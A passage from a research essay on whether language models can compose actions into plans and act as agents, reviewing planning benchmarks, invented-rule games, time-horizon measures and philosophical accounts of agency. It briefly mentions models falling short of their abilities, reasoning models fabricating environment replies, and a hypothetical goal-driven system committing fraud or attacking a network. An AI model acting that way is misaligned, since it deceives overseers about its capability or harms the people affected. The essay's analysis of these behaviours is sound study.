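| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
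| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting spanners) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, whose plans, Corrêa and colleagues note, repeat the same pattern of actions. On the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Blocksworld can also be solved by a routine. Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up, which always works and never requires working out how one stack affects another. Sokoban, where some mistakes can't be undone, has no such routine, and Gemini solved a third of its tasks. But Gemini also did badly on Rovers,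 where plans can be very long and the difficulty may be staying accurate rather than the lack of a routine.

All eight domains are public, so a model that recognises Sokoban despite the random strings can use what it has read about it. In that case, replacing the names doesn't make the domain unfamiliar. But Gemini lost a net seven tasks on the four domains it recognised and a net seven on the four it didn't. If it had relied heavily on recognising the domain, we would expect a larger loss on the four it didn't recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is more than recall of known domains.

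This is reasonable evidence, but a model can benefit from a resemblance without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The models also attempted each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks may be luck. For example, Gemini's score on Transport rose from 30 to 34 when the names became meaningless.

The names in a domain description can matter less when a model writes a program that makes the plans. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, models wrote Python programs meant to solve every problem in a domain, and the programs sometimes worked better when the description used meaningless symbols.

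Gemini wrote many more reasoning tokens when familiar names were disguised. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have run out of room on some tasks that it could otherwise have solved. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically needed seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. A company planning for a fleet of trucks would therefore have little reason to use a language model except to help write the PDDL file.

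### Sub-goals that interfere

A valid plan can still be wasteful, and the waste can reveal how a model found it. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. The model had to dig certain target blocks out of their towers and stack them in a given order. If no two targets are in the same tower, the shortest plan has length

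2 × (total number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Removing a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Moving a target onto the new tower also takes two, but the bottom target stays where it is. If three targets have three, zero and two blocks on top of them, the shortest plan removes five blocks and moves two targets, which takes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions. The best method uncovers each target in turn and adds it to the new tower. Work on one tower never affects the others.

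The researchers then put two targets in each tower, so the order of the goal could conflict with the order in which the model reached the blocks. Gemini found a valid plan for about 58 percent of problems, as before, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 percent. Its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think Gemini had learned an efficient strategy for independent sub-goals and fell back on a cruder one when the sub-goals interacted.

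Elsewhere they write that Gemini's successful plans match the theoretical optimum, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If 58 percent of plans were valid and 21 percent were optimal, most of the valid plans were longer than necessary, even in the easier test. The comparison between the two tests is still informative, because the second used the same blocks and actions and changed only the relations between the sub-goals.

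They also rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, without blocks or towers. This disguises the problems more deeply than new names do because it changes their form, though a solution in one form still corresponds to a solution in the other. Gemini could still solve large instances, but it began to fail intermittently at about 90 targets, whereas it found optimal plans with more than 100 in the ordinary version.

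### Domains with invented rules

Researchers have turned to new games to find problems with rules that no model could have read about. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink et al., 2026) contains 70 such games, 49 of which are kept private. Each game appears as a short line of text that the player changes by pressing keys. The player isn't told the rules or how to win. In one game, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals. In another, lilies grow only where roses have died.

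Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. However, the players were volunteers who liked puzzles, and some played for more than an hour, so their results don't measure average human ability. Most models played each game only once.

When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini a short description of the rules and the winning condition, with no advice on strategy, it won 69 of the 70. This result is the best evidence here that a language model can plan under new rules, because nobody could have trained Gemini on the private games, yet it used their rules correctly after reading a few sentences. The result also suggests that Gemini usually lost without the description because it hadn't worked out how the game behaved.

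However, the designers wanted the main difficulty of the games to be discovering the rules. Once a player knows that standing on a certain symbol triples the length of a bridge, they may have little left to plan. Some of the rules also resemble familiar ones, as in a game about knights who tell the truth and knaves who usually lie. So the result shows that Gemini can apply new rules over dozens of steps, but not that it could handle a 1,000-step plan in an entirely new domain.

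*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) names another test of unfamiliar rules, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of visual games without instructions. Battleday and colleagues argue that part of its difficulty is perception. When they converted five of its games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5 in a more elaborate harness, scored 95.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better than plain Opus 5 on the 20 hardest games in *DiG-bench*. Evidently, a system that can discover the rules of one collection of games won't necessarily do as well on another.

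Knowing the rules of a game is also not enough to play well against an opponent. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested inexpensive models on a newly invented strategy game and found that an agent limited to legal moves could still play worse than one that moved at random. The study did not test the strongest models, so it does not show how they would play.

### Composing text and composing plans

GPT-4 could at least sometimes combine five or six skills in a short text, while GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 planning tasks, and none when the names were replaced. These results don't establish that planning and combining text skills are separate abilities, because they come from different models and GPT-4.1 might have done badly at both. The 2023 Blocksworld results are more useful here because they come from GPT-4 itself.

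Compared with people, GPT-4 was strong at combining text skills and weak at planning, although its raw scores don't show this. It earned full marks on 12 percent of the stricter five-skill Skill-Mix tasks and solved 34 percent of the Blocksworld problems. But the tests differ in difficulty, and human performance gives a rough measure of how hard each one is. Skill-Mix took even its designers several minutes per text. Most people find it easy to rearrange five blocks, and the people Valmeekam and colleagues tested did much better than GPT-4.

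The tests also differ in ways that have little to do with composition. Many sentences can contain both a metaphor and a red herring, and the writer can choose a scene that makes them easier to include. Far fewer plans will solve a given problem, and one wrong action can make a plan fail. Skill-Mix also kept the familiar names of its skills. To match the disguised version of Blocksworld, a researcher would have to call a metaphor "func_16", define it in the prompt, and check whether GPT-4 could still combine it with four other disguised skills.

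GPT-4's record shows that a model can be good at combining features in a text without being a reliable planner. But its failure to benefit from the dictionary suggests that planning does use composition, since GPT-4 had both abilities the task required and rarely managed to apply one to the result of the other.

### What changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released less than four months later, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the increase to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. That training could have made the model better at composing actions, taught it to search for a plan in its written reasoning, or given it practice on similar problems.

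Written reasoning must account for some of it. Each model was instructed to provide only the plan. GPT-5 writes reasoning before its answer anyway, but GPT-4.1 doesn't, so if it followed the instruction, it had to produce hundreds of correct actions without any working. Shojaee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning. The reasoning gave no advantage on the smallest puzzles but a clear one on medium-sized puzzles. However, GPT-4 had gained only a few points from writing out each state, so room to write isn't enough by itself, and a model apparently has to learn how to use it.

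Models may also do little actual search there. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence in Gemini's reasoning that it simulates the effects of actions step by step. Corrêa and colleagues found a mixture of general techniques and domain-specific methods, such as moving every block to the table. Following a known method while keeping track of the state is useful, but it requires little search.

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40,000 solved problems from ten domains of the 2023 competition. It solved 82.9 percent of new problems in those domains and none in two other domains. Further training with a reward for valid plans did not help it transfer. Kambhampati's account of training as retrieval predicts this result, which shows that a model can score high on new problems in familiar domains without any general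 planning ability.

GPT-5's training data may also have included similar problems, since the domains had been public for two years when the model was released and OpenAI has not published the data. GPT-5's score fell by a quarter when the names changed, which suggests some dependence on familiar wording. But it still solved 152 tasks, and practice on the same domains does not easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at invented games when it was given the rules. Nobody tested GPT-5 on those games with the rules included.

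Better composition remains a possible explanation, but none of these results isolates it. In the experiments with small models, the models learned to chain operations by practising on sequences, and they did the chaining in written reasoning. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 in a similar way, all three explanations could describe the same training. To separate them, researchers could invent a domain, teach two copies of a model each action separately, have one copy also practise short sequences, and then compare the copies' plans. Both copies would have the same room for reasoning and the same knowledge of the actions. The test should include sub-goals that interfere with one another, because a model can achieve independent ones one at a time.

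## What acting on goals requires beyond planning

In most of these planning tests, the model only had to write a plan. The format also removed many of the reasons plans fail. A PDDL file lists every fact about the starting state, so the planner has nothing to find out. Each action has exactly the effects written in the file, so nothing fails along the way. The goal also stays in the file, so the planner can't lose track of it.

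A system could write excellent plans and still be bad at acting on them. Suppose it has to get a real package from Paris to London by Friday. Before it sends the truck to Dunkirk, it should realise that the ferry timetable matters and check whether the ferry runs on Thursday. When customs officers reply that they have received the papers, it should notice that they haven't yet cleared the package. If they reject the papers, it needs a new plan. And after two hundred messages about parking and fuel, it should still be working to deliver the package by Friday.

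*Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) casts doubt on whether language model agents meet the last requirement. It argues that their characteristic faults undermine their identity, continuity, persistence and consistency, and therefore their status as agents. A harness can compensate for some of these faults, for instance by keeping the goal "London by Friday" in a file and showing it to the model before every action.

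### Which systems count as agents

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a system needs before it counts as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests giving up the search for one definition and treating agency as a set of dimensions, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. A detailed account of this kind comes from Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, who proposes five dimensions:

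- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means seeking out or maintaining certain states in many different situations. A bacterium that avoids harmful substances has it, and so does a chess engine, but a pocket calculator doesn't.
- Autonomy means acting without someone else's prompting. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy means affecting the world without another's help.
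- Planning starts with having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they make others possible. It increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. On Dung's proposal, a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness has no agency, but that the other four dimensions of agency are conceptually independent of one another. Dung grants a language model without a harness minimal goal-directedness, because we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it aims at accurate text prediction. The model has no autonomy, since it waits for a prompt, and no efficacy, since it only produces text. Writing a long elevator plan doesn't give GPT-5 autonomy or efficacy.

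Composition is part of the fifth dimension rather than a dimension of its own. The beliefs Dung has in mind must be able to combine with other beliefs and with different motives. A system that could use the belief that the ferry runs on Thursday to plan deliveries but not a holiday would not meet this requirement.

Dung treats agency as a matter of degree, but Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws a sharp line. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning, which imitate correct examples, are not. Both learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, which the philosopher Fred Dretske considered enough for agency. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning its usefulness for getting something else later. An image classifier is scored on each label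 separately, whereas a game-playing system can learn to make a move that scores nothing now because it allows a better move later.

By this standard, learning to predict the next word doesn't make a model an agent, but later training might. Millière and Buckner report that Butlin has since applied the standard to language models connected to tools and memory. Many of these systems arguably meet it, because they change their behaviour in response to feedback to reach goals over several steps. Butlin denies that most of them have desires, because desires would require a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, and designers set these systems' goals.

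Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set a higher threshold in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They require a system's history, repertoire of behaviour and surroundings to constantly influence its actions and goals, which must influence those factors in turn. They conclude that language models are not yet agents but might become agents with added modules.

Millière and Buckner judge that language models still have very limited agency and are more like passive tools than actors that start things themselves. That seems right for a model that answers questions in a chat window, but it is harder to maintain when a harness starts the same model every morning, shows it the day's orders and lets it book ferries. The harness adds some autonomy and efficacy without changing the model's weights. So before asking whether a language model is an agent, we need to say whether we mean the network or the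 whole system.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Even with a harness, a system might not make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness by comparing a model's actual score on a task with two others, the score of random actions and the score the model would get if it fully used its relevant abilities:

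GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and full use of its abilities would produce an average of 18. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres it could have gained over random towers. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

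It is hard to find out what a model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10 percent of the height. If the model measured each block once, it would put blocks of 9 and 9.5 centimetres in the wrong order about 35 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent if it averaged 16 measurements of each.

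In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated builder's towers is the score the model would get if it made full use of its ability to estimate heights.

Everitt and colleagues also used three harder tasks. In the first, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide them into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In the second, it must also build the towers, while one action in five is replaced by a random one and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the updates. The last task combines all of this and also requires the model to measure the blocks.

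Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, which is larger than any block could be.

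The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. Another test partly supported this. The researchers made a tower collapse while the model was building it and recorded how high the model built afterwards. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness scores were more likely to rebuild.

### Whether the shortfall is a failure to compose

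The same kind of calculation can measure composition. In Zhao and colleagues' Skill-Mix experiment, a model succeeded with three skills at once far less often than its success with single skills predicted, and the natural explanation was that it couldn't combine them. Everitt and colleagues also predict performance on a whole task from performance on its parts, but they attribute the shortfall to a lack of goal-directedness. They need a reason to rule out the possibility that the model couldn't combine the parts.

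The researchers acknowledge that if a model doesn't understand how the parts fit together, its poor performance may reflect weak planning. They respond that the models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before deciding how to stack them. However, in three of the four tasks, they had to add a nudge before all the models reliably understood that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

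Comparing the tasks gives better evidence. Building the tallest two-block tower takes almost no skill at combining parts, since the model only has to measure the blocks, pick the two tallest and stack them. Finding two equal towers and building them despite random interference is much more complicated. If models fell short of their abilities because they failed to compose, they should fall further short on the complicated task. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made nearly full use of their abilities on that task and seemed to fall somewhat short on the simple one, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

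Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better at building the tall tower when it was told to "really go for it", and worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement shouldn't help a model that can't combine measuring with building. But even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its predicted score, so a lack of encouragement doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

GPT-4o's results look more like a failure to compose. It was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was its only task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to find the arrangement. Either giving up early or trouble combining the two steps could explain this.

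Even the missing measurements could have a cause other than low motivation. He et al. found that a model can learn an operation only for the situations in which it practised it. A model that lacked systematicity in this way might have learned to measure repeatedly when someone asks for a height, but not when a height is merely useful for something else. To check, researchers could tell the model to measure every block ten times before building. If its towers were then as tall as predicted, it must have been able to combine the steps all along, but this wouldn't explain why it hadn't measured enough without being told. Everitt et al. also mention that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish on time. A model trained this way might be pursuing a different goal quite effectively.

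The explanation matters for predicting what the model will do next. If the model can't combine the steps, it needs more training on sequences. If it can combine them but doesn't, its full ability may appear as soon as someone words the task differently or rewards thoroughness. In that case, a tester who looked only at scores on whole tasks would underestimate what the model could do.

These results are from older models. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but those often invented the replies that should have come from the environment, so the team left them out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also addresses the problem of distinguishing a lack of ability from a lack of effort. It changes the environment, gives the agent several goals, and looks for information about the goal in the model's activations before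 and after the model reasons. The agent coped well when the researchers changed the environment without making the task harder, but irrelevant things that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. Someone who saw only its failures might have concluded that it had no goal, when it was responding to the wrong cue.

### Tests in which the system has to act

Other tests put a system in an environment and record whether it completes the task, without trying to separate ability from effort. In ARC-AGI-3, the collection of visual games without instructions, a player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

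In September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software around the model that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, meaning what the model can see of its earlier work. Both results came out on the same day, so a newer model can't explain the difference. In a game without instructions, the player has to remember what it has already tried and what happened. Astra evidently did this much better with OpenAI's context management.

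The UK AI Security Institute has a longer exercise, with 32 steps on a simulated computer network, which an AI system completed for the first time in 2026. A system that had a 98 percent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish only about half the time. A completed run is therefore evidence of reliability, recovery from mistakes, or both, though a first success may also be partly luck.

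METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is an estimate of how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider it robust.

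The large increase in the horizon, from minutes to many hours, is better evidence of agency in the modest sense than a high score for written plans. A model that never checked its results would probably fail most jobs that take a person a whole day. But human time is only a rough measure of how much agency a task needs. A task may take a person four hours because it involves forty decisions, or because it involves a long manual that a model can read in seconds. The horizon also combines knowledge, planning, persistence and recovery in a single number, so we can't tell from it which of them improved.

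### Where composition happens in a harness

If software around a model can raise its score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, it is unclear which part of the system is doing the composing. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this question in their work on harnesses that divide long documents among fresh model calls. In the harness that generalized best, a main model writes a short program that cuts up the material, sends the pieces to other model calls and combines the answers. The main model only has to find a way of dividing the task.

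Zhang and colleagues tested whether a way of dividing one task carries over to another with different content. For example, they trained a model to search 300 documents for pieces with a similar writing style, then tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. The model generalized best in a harness with separate model calls, and poorly without a harness. Generalizing this way is a kind of compositional skill, because the main model reused a procedure with other parts, in a combination it hadn't been trained on.

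The method worked less well when the new tasks had a different structure. Training on short tasks raised the average score on eight harder tests by 7 points for a weaker model but only 2.4 points for a stronger one. After the training, the weaker model handed work to other calls in 36 percent of its attempts, down from 50 percent, so a harness that lets a model divide its work doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

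To get a larger improvement, the researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which studied example tasks from each test, worked out a program that could solve them, and built artificial practice tasks that the same program would solve. A model with 27 billion weights then trained on solutions that followed these programs. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of attempts in which it handed work to other calls rose from 43 to 97 percent. The stronger model had done much of the work of finding how to break down the tasks before the test, and the smaller one learned to apply the results.

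Zhang and colleagues also joined tasks into chains. They selected 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time and drew four at random for each chain. The model had to solve each task to unlock the next, with two attempts at each. If chaining added no difficulty, the model should have finished about 90 percent of the chains (0.975⁴), or more with the second attempts, but it finished only 55.2 percent. The model's true success rate on single tasks may be a little below 97.5 percent, since the researchers chose tasks it had done well on, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

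The model had tried to solve all four tasks in a single record of its work. A hint to start each task afresh by calling a new copy of the harness lowered the completion rate to 47.2 percent. After training on examples of how to do this, the model completed 77.5 percent. So part of the original failure came from the growing record, and starting afresh removed that part only once the model had learned when to do it. Without this comparison, an observer could easily have mistaken the failure for a lack of persistence.

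Developers can also package skills for a model as written instructions, sometimes with code, for jobs such as setting up a computer environment or running a set of tests. This makes each job more reliable because the model doesn't have to work out how to do it. But unless someone builds a separate system to choose the packages, the model still has to compose them by choosing the right ones and putting them in order. If it runs the tests before setting up the environment, they will fail.

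### Reaching goals that training left out

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose stock of skills grows during training. The system plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a pickaxe. A language model reads a description of the scene and chooses a sub-goal, and a small network with two million weights carries it out. At first, the language model can reliably choose only single actions, such as moving one step. When the two succeed at a longer goal together, the small network practises the entire sequence until it can do it alone. The language model can then choose that goal as a single step, such as "place table" when the larger goal is to make a pickaxe.

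Carta and colleagues compared this system with three others on goals absent from training. BOSS uses a language model to choose from a library of skills learned from demonstrations. FuN also sets sub-goals, but represents them as lists of numbers instead of words. POAD is a language model that chooses each individual action. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over five training runs.

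| Goal | In training? | HERAKLES | BOSS | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | Yes | 92 | 88 | 73 | 80 |
| Collect 4 woods | No | 91 | 55 | 8 | 7 |
| Make wood pickaxe | Yes | 47 | 37 | 11 | 75 |
| Make wood sword | No | 40 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Carta and colleagues call collecting four woods "compositional generalization", but the task only repeats a known goal, which is as simple as visiting a list of depots one after another. Even so, POAD's success rate falls from 80 percent for one wood to 7 percent for four, which is too large a drop to come from small errors adding up. If each collection succeeded independently 80 percent of the time, POAD would collect all four 41 percent of the time.

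The sword is a more interesting test because it requires a table and some wood, as the pickaxe does, and only the last action differs. BOSS dropped only from 37 to 33 percent, about as little as HERAKLES, despite the paper's claim that the other systems fail to reuse their skills here. The only two systems that transferred were also the only two in which a language model chose among named skills. This suggests that having named, reusable skills matters more than how HERAKLES acquires them. HERAKLES's small lead over BOSS means little because its results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points for the sword.

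### Composition without agency

A classical planner can compose but does almost nothing else. It doesn't rely on familiar names, and if it can plan a route from Paris to London, it can plan one back whenever the roads allow it. But it stops once it has printed the route. It won't detect that the tunnel is closed, and it has no motivation to meet a Friday deadline.

GPT-4 writing a Skill-Mix text is a less clear-cut example of the same thing. It combined five or six skills in a new way, then produced nothing more until the next prompt. On Dung's account, both systems may have minimal goal-directedness while they work, as a chess engine does, but neither has any autonomy or efficacy. A system can therefore be capable of composition with very little agency, and a high composition score isn't by itself evidence that a system will pursue goals.

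This separation is less reassuring about risk than it sounds, because a programmer can easily undo it with a loop that runs the planner, sends each action to the truck, checks the result and runs the planner again whenever something has changed. The planner is no better at composing, but the whole system now adjusts to closed tunnels. A tester who wants to know what a skilled model could do should therefore also test it in the best harness available, since later users may not limit it to a chat window.

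A model with great compositional skill may not use all of it in every harness. Everitt and colleagues found evidence of this, at least for models from early 2025. They also point out that full goal-directedness isn't always desirable, because most ethical principles forbid some ways of reaching a goal. A system that used every ability it had to make money might commit fraud, and a composition score doesn't measure which methods a system would avoid.

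### Agency without much systematicity

POAD shows that a system can also act on goals without much compositional skill. It made a wooden pickaxe in 75 percent of attempts, in newly generated game worlds that were only partly visible. It had to find trees, collect wood, place a table and craft the tool, choosing each action according to what it could see, which is agency in the modest sense. But it never made a sword, which takes the same steps except for the last action, whereas we would expect a person who could make one to be able to make the other.

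Many animals may pursue goals without recombining concepts. Dung credits all living things with minimal goal-directedness, and bacteria plainly don't recombine concepts. It is less clear whether more sophisticated animals can pursue their goals without doing so. Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which an animal learns which actions tend to work out well, from goal-directed control, in which it knows what an action leads to and what that outcome is worth. Suppose two couriers always turn left at the church to reach the port. One does it from habit, and the other knows that the port lies to the left and that ships leave from it. If they hear that no ships are sailing today, only the second has a reason to stop turning left. Psychologists test animals similarly by making a reward less attractive and observing whether the animal stops working for it.

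The second courier has combined knowledge of where a road leads with knowledge of what is worth reaching, so the higher levels of goal-directedness in Dung's account require some composition. But the courier doesn't need to be able to combine everything with everything, and might still be very bad at planning a delivery in the other direction. At the bottom of the scale, a system can easily be an agent without being systematic, but this is harder further up. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns agents at the top, which reach nearly every composed goal up to some depth, and it doesn't apply to POAD.

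A low score for composition is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless. In settings similar to its training environment, a system like POAD could persistently pursue a damaging goal by reliably repeating the same few moves. A low score does suggest that the system will have trouble when someone changes the goal or blocks its usual methods. That would limit the damage in unfamiliar settings, but it would do little to protect a computer network similar to those the system was trained on.
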